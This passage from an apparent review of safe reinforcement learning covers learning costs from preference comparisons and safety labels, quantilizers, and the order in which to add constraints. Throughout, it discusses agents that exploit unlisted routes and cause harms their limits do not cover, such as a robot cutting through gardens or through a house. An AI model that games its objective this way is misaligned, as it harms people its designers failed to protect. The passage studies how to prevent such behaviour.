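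### Learning limits from comparisons and labels

Experts can't always demonstrate a task, so other methods ask people to judge what the agent does. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learn a cost function from comparisons between pairs of runs and labels marking each run as safe or unsafe. They found that the standard statistical model for comparisons tends to underestimate the average cost when a few runs are much worse than the rest.

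Comparisons determine the order of the runs but not how far apart their costs are. Suppose the limit on average cost is 20 and four runs have true costs of 10, 10, 10 and 100. A learned model that assigns them 10, 10, 10 and 30 gets every comparison and every label right. Its average is 15, which meets the limit, but the true average is 32.5.

Their remedy is to push the learned cost of unsafe runs further above the limit, by a margin called a *dead zone*. Agents trained with the standard model exceeded the true limit on five of six simulated robot tasks, while agents trained with the dead zone met it on all six. On the goal task, which had a limit of 20, the average cost was 27.0 with the standard model and 18.5 with the dead zone. Too large a margin made the agent overcautious, and the method assumes that people's judgments contain no errors.

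In Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, an evaluator labels a stretch of behavior unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The algorithm gives that label to every step in the stretch and trains a classifier on the individual steps. The classifier may err on the side of caution by classifying a safe step as unsafe if the step often occurs near real violations. With enough data on every state, a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets the limit on the true cost.

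To save the evaluator's time, the algorithm selects only runs with enough unfamiliar states for labeling. In 7 of 11 simulated tasks, it came within about 80% of the best run of an agent that knew the true cost. On the goal task it earned 24.7 points at a cost of 35.1, below the limit of 40, but the evaluator labeled every step, which would be exhausting for a person. When Li and colleagues tested the same algorithm with a limit of 20, it earned only 5.8 points at a cost of 8.2. They suspect that labels on longer stretches made it overestimate the cost.

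Chirra and colleagues used a script instead of a human evaluator, and it consulted the benchmark's own cost function. All three studies scored their robots against a cost that the experimenters already had, so they measure how well a method recovers a known limit. That is easier than discovering a harm that nobody thought to write down. A person watching the agent could notice such a harm and label it unsafe, but only if the agent has already caused it, at least in simulation, and the recording shows it.

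### Limiting how hard the agent optimizes

Another kind of catch-all works without a description of the harm. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the *quantilizer*, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer takes options from an ordinary source, such as plans a person might write, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q instead of always choosing the highest-scoring option.

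Picking from the top fraction q makes any given option at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the ordinary source. For any harm H that can't be negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[H] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}[H].$$

If one ordinary plan in 10,000 causes a serious accident and q is 1%, the quantilizer has at most a 1% chance of causing one. This bound holds even if nobody listed the accident as a harm.

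Tightening a listed limit weakens this bound. Suppose a stricter collision limit rules out 90% of the ordinary plans, and the quantilizer picks from the top 1% of the rest. A given plan can now be up to 1,000 times as likely as before, instead of 100 times, so the bound on accidents rises from 1% to 10%. The designers can restore the original bound by raising q to 10% of the remaining plans, though this will usually lower the reward. So when designers tighten the limit on one harm, they have to optimize everything else less to keep the same protection against unlisted harms.

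The bound is useless if ordinary plans are often harmful. If one in 50 plans causes damage and q is 1%, the formula allows damage every time. The bound also covers only one choice, so a robot that quantilizes a thousand small steps gets a far weaker guarantee than one that picks a single plan for the whole day. Developers who keep a language model close to its original version during training rely on a similar idea, and the trained model keeps whatever harmful behavior the original had.

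### Where to add limits first

Since full coverage is rarely possible, designers need to decide which missing limits matter most. The theory suggests an order of work.

Practitioners can start by finding out which of their constraints bind and leave the slack ones for later. A constraint probably binds if its multiplier stays above zero after training has settled, or if reward rises when they loosen the limit a little.

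For each binding constraint, designers can then raise the penalty λ step by step and list the routes that become the best choice. For the three-policy robot, the gardens become the best choice at λ = 2/3 and driving slowly does at λ = 4. The scores also show which route comes next before the robot takes it. At λ = 0.5, driving fast is worth 8 points, the gardens 7.5 and driving slowly 4, so the gardens are next. Where nobody can list the routes, designers can train agents at several values of λ and compare what they do.

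The next step is to measure the harms along those routes and keep the records out of training. A route should be limited early if the agent is likely to switch to it soon and people would mind the added harm more than they value the reduction in the harm already constrained. Harms that fall as the existing limit tightens are less urgent. This takes more work than adding penalties for bad habits during training, but it can identify a harmful route before the agent learns to use it.

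After adding a limit, the designers have to repeat the search, because the new limit may make another route worthwhile. If they forbid damage to the gardens, the robot switches directly from driving fast to driving slowly at λ = 1.5. No new harm appears, so they can stop searching. They have to search again when the robot gains a new ability, since a robot that learns to climb stairs may find a shortcut through someone's house. Wang and Huang's model predicts that as an agent gains tools, evaluators will cover a shrinking share of what it can do.
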